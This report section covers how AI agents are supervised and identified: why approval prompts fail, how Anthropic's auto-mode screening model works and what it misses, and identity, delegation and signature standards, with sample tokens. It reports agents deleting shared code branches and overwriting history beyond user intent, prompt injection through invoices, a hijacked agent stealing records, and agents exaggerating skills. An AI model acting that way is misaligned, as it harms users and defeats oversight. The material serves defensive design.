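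People respond less and less to something that keeps recurring without consequence, which psychologists call habituation. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) includes a three-week field experiment with permission warnings on people's phones. People heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

Habituation can cancel the benefit of asking for approval more often, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the firm's agent takes 200 actions a month, four of them harmful. The bank's software ranks the actions by risk, imperfectly, and prompts the owner to approve those ranked riskiest.

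| Actions the owner must approve | Harmful actions among them | Share of those the owner catches | Harmful actions caught per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 20 riskiest | 2 | 60% | 1.2 |
| The 60 riskiest | 3 | 40% | 1.2 |
| All 200 | 4 | 15% | 0.6 |

When prompts increase from 20 to 60, the owner sees one more harmful action but reads less carefully and catches no more than before. Asking about every action halves the number caught. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test is steeper than the first step in the table. At those rates, the extra prompts would have to more than triple the number of dangerous commands the user sees for the user to catch as many as before.

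The calculation assumes that attention drops equally for every prompt. In a survey of software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 70.1% said they paid more attention when the work was important or risky. If they do, routine prompts do less damage than the table suggests. But practitioners first have to recognise which requests are risky, and most of Anthropic's testers failed to recognise a clear case.

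### When people look and still miss the problem

Oversight can also fail without fatigue. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing agents that wrote code, some of which had defects that produced no visible error. The participants kept running tests and inspecting the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

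*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that some took similar shortcuts, treating passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct. An owner who checks that an invoice has the right supplier and a plausible amount does much the same, because neither check would reveal a changed account number.

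The study closest to ordinary shopping had more favourable results. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked people to supervise an agent as it used websites with manipulative designs, such as boxes already ticked to accept advertising. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the design when supervising the agent. They often avoided it by ending the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, without having noticed the manipulation.

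People also focused on the product the agent had picked and ignored the others on the page. With the agent, they reported not noticing the manipulation in 66% of responses, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Thirteen participants said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. One assumed it had bought the cheapest item, then asked whether that was right.

### Asking only about important steps

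When the agent in Tang and colleagues' study asked for confirmation, such as before placing an order, people almost always examined what it was about to do. Participants also wanted to make decisions about money themselves, especially if they would be hard to undo, but were glad to leave searching and form-filling to the agent. Both findings support using a few prompts at important moments, but the study didn't compare few prompts with many, and people who examine an order may still miss a problem with it. Tang and colleagues warn that a confirmation with no supporting information can become a "blind approval".

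The system must also ask for approval at the right moments. In Europe's payment data, transfers to payees on a customer's trusted list had a higher fraud rate than transfers in general. That counts against letting the firm's agent pay familiar accounts without asking, although its spending limits would still cap the loss.

### Approving a whole plan

An agent can also reduce prompts by showing the user its plan before it starts. NIST calls an approved plan a "flight plan" and thinks it could reduce consent fatigue. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans and 3% of its individual permission requests.

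People evidently engage more with a plan than with a single command, but it isn't clear from the figures that they catch more harm. A user may reject a plan because it is slow or clumsy, or because they have changed their mind. A plan is also an early draft, so people are more likely to correct it than a single command, which is usually routine.

An approved plan can also be too vague to protect anyone. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of a project's code). The agent deleted branches on the shared server, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A plan that only repeated the user's words would have passed review.

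Card payments are a rough parallel for approval in advance. A customer can authenticate once and let a merchant charge the card later, as with a subscription. In 2024, the fraud rate on these later charges was 0.12% to 0.15% by value, according to the EBA and ECB, compared with 0.091% for remote card payments overall. A signed mandate with a tight limit, as in AP2, might result in less fraud, but nobody has published fraud figures for mandates that agents use.

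### Letting software screen the routine actions

Anthropic has gone furthest in replacing prompts. In its "auto mode", a separate AI model decides whether each potentially harmful action may go ahead. Anthropic describes the process in four steps:

1. Fixed rules let through actions with little potential for harm, such as reading files or editing code inside the project.
2. A fast check answers yes or no on everything else, and leans towards blocking.
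3. If the fast check objects, the model reasons through the case and makes the final decision.
4. If the action stays blocked, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a human takes over.

The screening model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent has read, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. A separate program scans that material and flags anything suspicious to the agent.

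In the first published tests, the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

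Outside testers have since examined the system at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built synthetic attacks. The share that got through fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the screening. Trajectory Labs tested 72 prompt injections, ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but very few succeeded without it either, so this result is weak evidence of how well the screening works. In the same test, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it had full access, but only 5.83% succeeded when OpenAI's own automatic review was turned on.

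Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, so auto mode's screening may not explain the whole gap.

The forged invoice would be hard for this design to catch. The screening model would receive the owner's instruction to "deal with this" and a request to pay €4,800, but not the invoice. It couldn't detect the changed account number unless someone gave it the firm's payment history. Anthropic accepts a similar limitation in programming, where the model can't always determine whether the agent looked up the name of a job or made it up. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In October 2026 it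 announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, although the August test data cover only Claude Code.

### Writing clearer prompts

Many approval prompts show a command and leave the user to work out what it will do. The study of file damage gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation but runs whatever code is in the script. A better prompt would list the files the command will change or delete. Tang and colleagues suggest that an agent should also show the pages it read, the options it considered and the warning signs it found.

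Showing users more information can backfire if it takes too long to read. In the interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?*, several practitioners said they skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because there was too much of it. One felt that following it closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

Tests of better prompts are still small. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) compared a redesigned permission prompt with an ordinary one, but it had only 16 participants, too few to measure how often people would catch a rare dangerous request. European payments show on a much larger scale that clear prompts have limits. Banks must already show customers the amount and the payee, yet manipulation of customers has kept growing.

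### Which actions the evidence covers

In most research on agents, approval prompts arrive dozens at a time in the window where the person is already working. An owner who gets two payment requests a month on a separate phone has much less reason to approve them without reading. That owner may also be easier to mislead, because an agent that has accepted a fraudulent invoice presents it as ordinary business. None of these studies tests that situation, even though the payment protocols are designed for it.

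Researchers have relied on simulations to study approval requests involving email, calendars and personal data. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants go through a fictional day of 18 actions, from sorting an inbox to planning a trip. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), participants answer questions about hypothetical requests to share data, a quarter of which include information the agent doesn't need. Such studies are an inexpensive way to compare designs, but participants can't lose a job or a customer by approving too quickly.

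There is least evidence on whether human approval stops agents from sending confidential records to the wrong person. Fraud statistics don't include such leaks, and a refund can't reverse them. A hospital that requires approval before an agent sends patient files is assuming that findings from payments and programming also apply to medical records. It would learn more by mixing a few false requests in with the real ones and counting how many its staff refuse.

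## What exactly is verified when an agent's identity is verified?

When the owner approves a payment on their phone, the bank knows who approved it but may know little about the software that requested it. The token in the step-up exchange identified the owner and listed the `client_id` as "purchasing-agent", which is the name of a product. The company that sells the agent may be running thousands of copies at once, several of them for the same firm, and every copy has the same `client_id`.

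Standards engineers discussed what an agent's identity refers to at an IETF meeting in San Francisco in November 2026. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, admits that the field has "not always been terribly precise" about the difference between a piece of software and one running instance of it. Flanagan's example is an agent that creates a subagent to do part of a job. What others need to know about the subagent depends on their purpose. A shop that wants to limit traffic has to tell the running copies apart. A bank about to release money cares more about what the account holder authorised, and a court would want the name of a company.

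### Six things that "identity" can mean

| Meaning | In the example | Who could vouch for it | What the bank learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software product | The purchasing agent, as registered with the bank | The vendor, using a key it registered | Whose software is asking |
| Running instance | The copy that is handling today's invoices | The platform that started it | Which copy to slow down, cut off or investigate |
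| Model | The AI model behind the agent, and its version | The platform, or special hardware | Which model the agent was set up to use |
| Operator | The company that runs the agent | Whoever checked the company's registration | Whom to contact or hold responsible |
| Principal | The firm, represented by its owner | The bank itself, or another login provider | Whose money is at stake |
| Authority granted | Payments of up to €500 | The owner, through the server that issues the token | What the agent may do |

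Any of these can change while the others stay the same. The operator can switch to a new model without changing the product's name. The owner can lower the spending limit without touching the software. Two companies can run copies of the same model with different instructions. Otsuka and colleagues point out that such copies share an identity at the level of the model even though they behave differently.

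Calling an agent "verified" therefore means little unless we know what was checked. For example, a bank that confirms the vendor's key still does not know whether the firm hired the agent.

### How a company identifies its own agents

Agents are easiest to identify inside one company, where the IT department controls both the agents and most of the services they use. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) describes the IETF's design for this. In this design, a "workload" is a piece of software that does a job, and a "trust domain" is a group of systems under common security rules. Every workload gets an identifier that is unique within its trust domain. In SPIFFE, a widely used specification that fits this design, identifiers look like web addresses, such as `spiffe://firm.example/agents/purchasing`.

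Anyone can type such an address, so the agent also needs a way to prove that the address belongs to it. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, explain how existing standards provide one. In outline:

1. The company's platform starts the agent.
2. A credential service checks facts about it, such as which machine it is on and where its code came from.
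3. If the facts satisfy the company's rules, the service issues a signed credential that ties the identifier to a public key.
4. When the agent contacts another system, it proves that it holds the matching private key.
5. The service renews the credential before it expires, and can repeat the checks.

The agent can give its proof when it opens a connection or attach one to each message. In WIMSE, a proof attached to a message is signed, expires quickly and names the intended recipient, so a thief who copies it can't use it elsewhere. Kasselman and colleagues also require operators to keep credentials away from the AI model. The code around the model holds the private key, so injected text can't make the model reveal it.

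WIMSE does not settle whether an identifier refers to a product or an instance. According to Salowey and colleagues, it may stand for a logical workload, a service or one running copy, depending on the issuer's policy, and the recipient has to know that policy. Notes from a June 2026 meeting of the IETF's OAuth group record a question about whether agents could simply use WIMSE identities "and be done", followed by a reminder that an instance needs its own identifier, separate from that of its class.

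McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile*, proposes that the platform assign each agent session an identifier that would stay the same until the session ended and never be reused. McGuinness rejects using the agent's key as the identifier because platforms routinely replace keys, for example when they move an agent to another machine, and the logs would then show a new agent each time.

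### Tokens that name both the user and the agent

In the OpenID Foundation white paper, South argues that agents should stop impersonating their users and instead use delegation, where the agent proves that it acts for the user but remains distinguishable from them. OAuth has had a way to express this, token exchange, since 2020.

To see how it works, suppose for now that one company runs both the purchasing agent and the payment agent, and that the bank's authorization server issues all the tokens. The owner has authorised payments of up to €500. The purchasing agent's token, shortened and with invented names, combines token exchange with the instance identifiers that McGuinness proposes:

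```
{"sub": "owner@firm.example", "client_id": "purchasing-agent",
 "scope": "accounts.read payments",
 "authorization_details": [{"type": "payment_limit",
   "currency": "EUR", "max_amount": "500.00"}],
 "cnf": {"jkt": "key-A"},
 "act": {"sub": "https://agents.example/instances/purchase-12"}}
```

The first `sub` identifies the principal. The `act` entry, short for "actor", identifies the running instance acting for the principal, and `cnf` identifies the key that instance must hold.

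The €480 invoice with the false account number arrives. The purchasing agent starts a payment agent to deal with it, and the payment agent asks the authorization server for a token of its own:

```
POST /token
grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&subject_token=TOKEN_OF_PURCHASE_12
&actor_token=SIGNED_EVIDENCE_ABOUT_PAYMENT_7
&scope=payments
&authorization_details=EUR_480.00_TO_DE02...
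```

The server checks both documents and issues a narrower token:

```
{"sub": "owner@firm.example", "client_id": "purchasing-agent",
 "scope": "payments",
 "authorization_details": [{"type": "payment_initiation",
   "instructedAmount": {"currency": "EUR", "amount": "480.00"},
   "creditorAccount": {"iban": "DE02..."}}],
 "cnf": {"jkt": "key-B"},
 "act": {"sub": "https://agents.example/instances/payment-7",
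   "act": {"sub": "https://agents.example/instances/purchase-12"}}}
```

The nested `act` entries show the delegation chain, in which payment-7 acts for purchase-12, which acts for the owner. The payment agent can't read the firm's accounts, and it can make only one payment, to one account. If the payment agent had asked for €4,800, the server should have refused, because the purchasing agent had authority to pay only up to €500 and couldn't delegate more than that.

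A hijacked agent can still be traced when it acts through subagents, because the server keeps the parent agent's entry in every token further down the chain. McGuinness's draft also lets the `act` entry include the model's name and version. In the draft's example, a project tracker lets an agent edit issues only if the agent's model is recent enough.

The bank still has to write sensible rules about what the token permits. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), written by engineers from several large technology companies, works through an agent that processes invoices. Its sample rule permits a payment only if all of the following hold:

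- the agent has the role of invoice agent
- the user works in accounts payable
- the amount is at most 5,000
- the supplier is on an approved list
- a risk score is below 70

The forged €4,800 invoice would pass the amount check. As with a signed mandate, the approved list would stop it only if the list contained account numbers, regardless of the agents' names.

### Stolen tokens and cancelled permissions

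The `cnf` entry makes a stolen token useless by itself. For each request, the agent must send a new signature made with the key that the entry identifies, and a thief who has copied only the token can't produce one.

The protection is weaker for an agent on someone's own computer, where malicious software may be able to copy the key along with the token. McGuinness also notes that anyone who logs in to the agent platform as the owner can start a new agent there, and the platform will confirm it as the owner's. This makes the firm's password for the agent platform almost as sensitive as its banking password.

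The simplest way to cancel an agent's access is to let its credentials expire. Kasselman and colleagues present short lifetimes as an alternative to explicit cancellation, and the Coalition for Secure AI suggests that delegated tokens last from seconds to minutes. If a token lasts longer, the service needs a way to revoke it early. An instance identifier lets the bank block purchase-12 without affecting the vendor's other customers, whereas with only a `client_id` it would have to block the whole product.

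Revocation should also reach every agent further down the chain, so cancelling purchase-12 should stop payment-7. That rule is awkward to apply if a payment agent works for several parent agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a November survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), describes VERA, a system that handles this by cancelling single links in the chain. A shared agent remains reachable as long as one independent line of authorisation still leads to it.

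### What breaks at the company boundary

In the original story, the payment agent belonged to another company. The bank's server may have no information about that company, and the firm's internal identifiers mean nothing outside the firm. Reece (2026) lists the resulting problems in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, a problem statement submitted to the WIMSE group in August, and argues that no widely deployed mechanism lets a service independently check a multi-step delegation that began in another organisation.

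The trouble starts with the keys. The bank can download the payment company's public keys automatically, but the download doesn't prove that they belong to the real company and not to an impostor with a similar name. Someone has to make that connection once, for instance by checking a business register. After that, the company can sign each new key with its old one, so the bank doesn't have to start again. (Recognising unfamiliar agents on the open web raises further problems.)

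Narrowing also becomes hard to check. The second token above lists both agents but omits the purchasing agent's €500 limit. This is harmless if the bank issued both tokens and compared them. If the payment company's server issued the second one, the bank has to trust that a company it doesn't know respected the limit and left the firm's name unchanged as the principal.

One remedy, used in a research system that Zhou and Zhang mention, is the "macaroon", a token to which any holder can add restrictions but from which nobody can remove them. Each new restriction changes the token's cryptographic seal in a way that the issuer can recompute. A bank that issued such a token could therefore check every restriction after it had passed through any number of companies, but would not know who those companies were.

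Revocation across companies involves a trade-off. Suppose the firm dismisses its purchasing agent. The bank could check every request with the firm's server, but that would be slow, would fail whenever the server was down, and would let the firm see where and when its agent was active. The bank could instead keep a local list of cancelled permissions, which is always slightly out of date. Reece accepts the list but says that once it reaches a set age, the bank should refuse requests until it has a newer one.

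A requirement for human approval can also get lost when a task is passed on. The owner may have told the purchasing agent to ask before paying a new account, but the payment company may never have received that instruction. Reece would write the requirement into the delegated permission, so that later agents could make it stricter but not remove it.

Companies that already deal with each other can avoid much of this by agreeing beforehand whose tokens to accept. Salowey and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which one company's server swaps an internal identity for a token that the other company's server is set up to recognise. According to IETF notes from July, Brian Campbell, who works on both sets of standards, divided the work in a similar way, with WIMSE used inside a trust domain and OAuth outside it.

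### Letting the user sign the delegation

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed a design in which the service doesn't have to take the agent company's word for what the user allowed. A third party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the person granted the necessary permissions. The design uses three tokens:

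- The user's ID token comes from an ordinary login provider and is the same as in everyday logins.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and may describe its capabilities, its limits and its links to other systems.
- The delegation token states what the agent may do and when the permission ends. The user signs it, and it contains references to the other two tokens, such as their hashes.

The references link the tokens in the set, so the hash no longer matches if someone attaches the owner's delegation token to a different agent. The delegation token refers to one agent, so the payment agent would need its own. The bank can also check the owner's signature itself, but it has to trust the login provider, and the owner needs a signing key that the agent can't reach.

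The agent-ID token can also show a service what the agent can't do. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal gives it the full record, including a specialist's video assessment, but the agent can only process text, so it bases its diagnosis on the text alone. The doctor overlooks the standard caveat at the end. With a token that listed the agent's limits, the portal could have asked for a human to review the video.

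People will usually describe permissions in plain language, which is too vague for software to enforce reliably. South and colleagues suggest that an AI model translate the user's words into formal rules, which the user then checks. They recommend that the rules restrict resources, such as files, databases and accounts, more than tasks. Ordinary software can block access to a folder even if someone tricks the model, but it can't easily judge whether an agent is "drafting a report".

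They leave the accuracy of the translation to future work. The final check also depends on the user reading the rules, and people who approve dangerous commands without noticing may approve a badly drafted rule just as easily. Later in 2025, Nagabhushanaradhya's *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* proposed a related extension to the OpenID Connect login standard, with standard fields for an agent's identity, its delegation chain and evidence about its software.

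### Evidence of what is running

None of the tokens described so far proves which code or model the agent is running. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that an attacker could replace the approved model and the agent would keep operating with its old credentials. Attestation, meaning signed evidence about an agent's software or hardware, is supposed to detect this.

In the strongest form, the agent's code runs in a sealed area of the processor that even the machine's administrator can't read or alter. The hardware creates a key there and signs a statement linking the key to a measurement of the code, essentially a hash. An outside service compares the measurement with the expected value and, if they match, issues a short-lived credential for that key. If someone changes the code, the measurement changes too, and the agent can't get a new credential.

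Most claims about agents have weaker backing. McGuinness distinguishes three levels:

| Who or what backs the claim | What the bank relies on |
| --- | --- |
| The platform that runs the agent | The platform's own records |
| Special hardware | The chip maker, and a correct list of approved code |
| A party independent of the platform | That party's honesty and access |

When a platform vouches for an agent running on its owner's laptop, it normally confirms only that it issued the session to a logged-in account and linked that session to a key. This doesn't show whether the laptop is infected with malware.

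Hardware evidence also may not cover the model. Kasselman and colleagues describe the agent as a program that calls a model, and the model often runs on another company's servers. Measuring the firm's program, however accurately, does not verify those servers unless their owner supplies evidence too. A hash of the code and the model does not cover instructions that the operator loads separately, and these can change the agent's behaviour completely.

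The evidence can also become outdated. McGuinness's draft requires a platform to issue new evidence after it changes an agent's main model, but the authorization server can't detect when a platform fails to do so. In the draft's example, the evidence is valid for five minutes and the access token for 30 minutes, so a service could rely on a description of the model that is 35 minutes old, or older if the agent renews its token without new evidence. The description also covers only the main model, and the platform may send some steps to other models.

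### Harm from a correctly identified agent

The forged €480 invoice passes all of these checks. Both agents are genuine and the authority narrowed properly at each step, but the false account number went from the invoice into the token. McGuinness states that instance identity doesn't restrict what a hijacked agent does within its permissions.

Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that helps an agent decide from information that gives it authority. An agent can learn from an invoice how much the firm owes, but it shouldn't accept the invoice as authorisation for a new bank account, any more than it should accept a letter from a stranger. None of the identity checks enforces this automatically, but a bank or operator could do so by accepting new account numbers only from a supplier record that the owner controls.

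An agent can also exceed what its principal wanted while staying within its permissions. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user asks an assistant to prepare a report from approved records. The assistant could process the records locally or disclose them to another company by sending them to an outside service. Permission to read a document doesn't include permission to pass it on, but a broad token may allow both.

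An agent that serves several customers can mix them up, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. For example, an agent authorized to make payments might pay one firm's invoice from another firm's account. Reece would require two checks for each action, one on whether the agent may make payments and one on whether the customer it is acting for may use the account. Giving the agent all of the customer's rights would pass both checks, but anyone who hijacked the agent would then control everything the customer can access.

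The whole chain is also irrelevant if the agent can still use the owner's banking login, as in the original story. Reece calls such leftover access "ambient authority" and leaves it out of scope, because no token can show that a delegation governed an action the agent could have taken without it. The bank can refuse agents that log in with a customer's password only if it can tell them apart from the customer.

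### Is identity worth having if it doesn't confer authority?

Flanagan argues that knowing which software is making a request does little to help a service decide whether to allow it. A service can also confirm that an agent has authority without learning who granted it, much as an usher checks a ticket without asking for a name. On this view, some proposals collect identity information when a service needs only proof of permission.

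Unnecessary identification also reduces privacy. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If the airline, hotel and payment company could all link their records to one agent, they could learn far more about that person than which websites the agent visited. McGuinness concedes that an instance identifier connects everything an agent does during its lifetime, and recommends that each instance last only for a single task or session.

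Defenders of agent identity can accept all this and still want it for attribution and for limiting damage. *Client instances are actors not new clients*, a companion post to McGuinness's work, describes a planning agent that steals customer records using a valid token, valid permissions and a valid key. The company that owns the records can identify the product responsible but not the specific copy, so it can't shut down that copy alone. An instance identifier could have helped the company stop the theft sooner, though it wouldn't have prevented it.

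This is a design argument, with no measurements of how much damage per-agent identity avoids. It also depends on the platform assigning identifiers honestly. If a platform gives one identifier to a whole pool of agents, the bank must again block all of them to stop one, and McGuinness warns that the authorization server cannot directly check whether a platform has done this.

Verifying the agents' identities would rule out some of the five explanations for the disputed payment that fitted the bank's original record. A token that names payment-7 and purchase-12 rules out a direct login by the owner or by a thief with the banking password. But a thief could still have logged in to the agent platform and started both agents from there. The token also doesn't show whether an agent misread the invoice or was misled by a prompt injection, because the chain records which agents acted but not what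 they had read.

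## How can a website tell a legitimate agent from an impostor?

The firm's purchasing agent also visits online shops it has never dealt with. A bank and an agent company can agree in advance whose tokens to accept, but a shop that serves the public gets requests from thousands of programs it has no agreement with. Some shop for real customers, while others copy product listings, test stolen card numbers or buy up scarce goods for resale. Any of them can claim to be a well-known agent.

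### Why names and addresses are weak evidence

Every request to a website includes a few lines of text called headers. One of them, the User-Agent header, names the software that sent the request. An agent's operator can put the agent's name there, but so can anyone else. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, add that even an honest agent may need the header to identify its browser instead. Many agents browse with Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, and present themselves as Chromium so that pages display properly.

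A site can also check the internet address a request came from. Some operators publish lists of the addresses their agents use, so a site can refuse a request that uses an agent's name but comes from an unlisted address. This stops careless impostors. But agents often run on rented cloud machines whose addresses belong to the cloud company, and little links such an address to the operator renting it. Dedicated addresses are expensive and may have a bad reputation from earlier use. An agent that works inside the user's own browser sends requests from the user's internet address, and no operator can list the addresses of all its customers.

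A separate secret for each site would be stronger evidence, but an agent can't arrange one with every shop on the web before its first visit.

Agents are easy to impersonate, and it is hard to measure how often this happens. A website can count requests that use a known agent's name but come from an unlisted address. That count will include some requests from genuine agents on new machines, and it will miss impostors who rent machines in a listed address range.

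### How an agent signs its requests

Web Bot Auth replaces the claimed name with a digital signature. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which protects websites and filters their traffic, and Major works at Google. An IETF working group has adopted their draft, dated September 2026, but has not finished the standard. The process has four steps:

1. The operator creates a key pair. The private key stays with the software that sends the agent's requests.
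2. The operator publishes the public key in a directory, which is a small file at a fixed location on its website.
3. The agent signs selected parts of each request and adds the directory's web address.
4. The shop fetches the directory, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature with the key it finds there.

Here is a shortened request from the purchasing agent, with invented names:

```
GET /printer-toner HTTP/1.1
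Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://agents.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
  "signature-agent";key="sig");
  created=1796464800;expires=1796465100;
  keyid="NFcWBst6...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:jdq0SqOw...:
```

`Signature-Agent` gives the address of the directory, and `keyid` identifies which key the shop should use. The brackets list what the agent has signed: the type of request, the shop's domain, the page and the directory address. The signature expires five minutes after the agent creates it. If someone copies the request and sends it to another shop, the domain no longer matches and the check fails.

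The draft requires less than this example includes. An agent may sign only the shop's domain and the directory address, and anyone who copies such a request can reuse the signature for any page or order at that shop until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours, which could still give a thief up to a day to use the signature.

Even the example wouldn't protect the contents of an order unless the agent also added a hash of the order and signed the hash. The draft leaves this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages. A shop that takes orders from agents would be wise to require the signed hash, and the protocol lets it reject a request and ask for a new signature.

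The shop has to confirm that the key used to sign a request came from the directory the request names. Suppose the shop has saved a copy of a key that an impostor published on its own website. The impostor then signs a request with that key but gives the directory address of a famous agent. If the shop looks up the key alone, it will find it, accept the signature and credit the request to the famous agent, whose operator has no way to notice.

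A check can also end without an answer, for instance if the directory is offline. Meunier and Major advise shops to record such a request as "unverified" rather than "invalid", and to fall back on whatever they did before. They also warn against drawing conclusions from a missing signature, since most web requests have none.

If a thief steals the private key, the operator can remove the matching public key from the directory. But a shop with a saved copy of the directory will keep accepting the stolen key until that copy expires, which takes a day in the draft's example. The protocol has no faster way to cancel a key.

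### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves only that the sender holds a key published at a certain web address, not that the operator is honest, that the agent is harmless or that a customer authorised the request. An impostor can register a domain that looks like a famous agent's, publish keys there and sign valid requests. If caught, it can switch to another domain. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this. Their protocol is meant to let honest agents identify themselves so that sites can recognise them from one visit to the next.

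Recognition is still useful to a shop because it lets an agent build a reputation. The shop can give more generous limits to an agent that has behaved well for six months, without worrying that an impostor will exploit them by copying its name. A fraudster who keeps changing domains starts each time with no reputation, like any new agent.

Like a `client_id`, the signature usually identifies a product rather than an individual copy of it. If the agent uses a remote browser run by another company, the agent and the browser can both sign the request. The shop then has evidence that the browser passed on a request with the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it. Showing that authorisation requires a delegation chain like the one in the bank's tokens.

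### Visa's version for shops

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare and announced in October 2025, uses the same kind of signature for shopping. The main difference is that Visa approves agents before supplying their keys to shops, whereas in Web Bot Auth an operator publishes its own keys and the shop must decide whether to trust the operator.

The agent signs the shop's domain and the page, and adds a label showing whether it is browsing or paying. It also includes a random number that the shop should accept only once, so a copied request fails even if it arrives within seconds.

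An agent can attach two more signed pieces of data. One helps the shop recognise the customer and find an existing account, for example by a disguised email address. The other contains payment details. Both repeat the random number from the request, which prevents a thief from attaching them to a different request.

A shop therefore learns that Visa has approved the agent and which customer the agent claims to represent, but not whether the customer wanted this purchase, which a signed mandate is meant to show.

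### Tying an agent to a company or a person

A shop could use Web Bot Auth to verify that an agent belongs to agents.example. To know whom it could sue, the shop would also need someone to check the operator's legal identity and sign a statement about it.

Many companies already have a legal entity identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that banks and regulators use to identify the parties to financial trades. A verifiable LEI is a signed digital credential that contains the code, and the company can use it to vouch for people who act on its behalf. GLEIF, the foundation that oversees the system, has proposed extending verifiable LEIs to payments by AI agents. *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (McConvey, 2026) describes the aim as establishing who sent an agent, what it can do and for how long.

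In the invoice story, such a credential would have shown the bank which registered company was behind the payment agent. But fraudsters can register companies too, and a private person who sends an agent to buy shoes has no LEI.

An agent, or whoever sets it up, can instead create its own decentralised identifier (DID) and publish the matching public key in a record that others can look up. The record is often on a distributed ledger, a database that many organisations maintain together so that none of them can quietly change it. Anyone can create as many DIDs as they like. By itself, a DID shows that a visitor is the same one as last time, much like a Web Bot Auth address, but it doesn't require a web domain.

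Other organisations can then issue verifiable credentials to the identifier. These are signed statements such as "this agent belongs to a licensed travel agency". The check at a shop would go roughly like this:

1. The agent gives its identifier, and the shop replies with a fresh random number.
2. The agent signs the number together with the credential.
3. The shop looks up the agent's public key and checks that signature.
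4. The shop looks up the issuer's public key and checks the issuer's signature on the credential.
5. The shop decides whether it trusts that issuer to make that kind of statement.

Cryptography can't determine which credential issuers a website should trust. In *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025) leave open who should choose trustworthy issuers and under what law. They suggest adapting the European Union's official lists of trusted issuers, which now serve people and companies.

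KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System) is a specification for identity and delegation that combines these methods in one framework. Vouched, a company that sells identity checks, donated it in March 2026 to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group. The foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) describes demonstrations in which a shop could verify the agent, the human buyer and the buyer's permission before a purchase went through. The announcement gives no figures on how often the checks failed or how well they prevented fraud.

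KYA-OS has three levels. An operator can meet the first with ordinary login tokens. The second requires decentralised identifiers, signed delegation and a way to cancel permissions. The third adds permanent audit records and management of credentials throughout their life. A shop told that an agent "supports KYA-OS" should ask which level, because the first may add little to the OAuth tokens the shop already accepts.

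| What the agent presents | What the shop learns | What an impostor would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A name in a header | What the sender calls itself | Only the name |
| A Web Bot Auth signature | The sender holds a key published at a certain web address | The private key, or control of that website |
| A signature under Visa's protocol | Visa has approved the agent | The private key, or Visa's approval of a dishonest agent |
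| A decentralised identifier alone | This is the same sender as last time | The private key |
| A credential based on a verifiable LEI | A registered organisation is behind the agent | The organisation's key, or a shell company that passes the checks |
| A credential about a verified person | Someone has checked the buyer's identity | The buyer's key, or a stolen identity that passes the checks |

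A credential can also be genuine but out of date. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the security firm Trustwave of the cards on which agents advertise their skills to other agents. A malicious agent could exaggerate its skills and win most of the work without faking its identity. AgentDID therefore asks an agent for evidence of its current condition, such as its workload, when another agent wants to use it.

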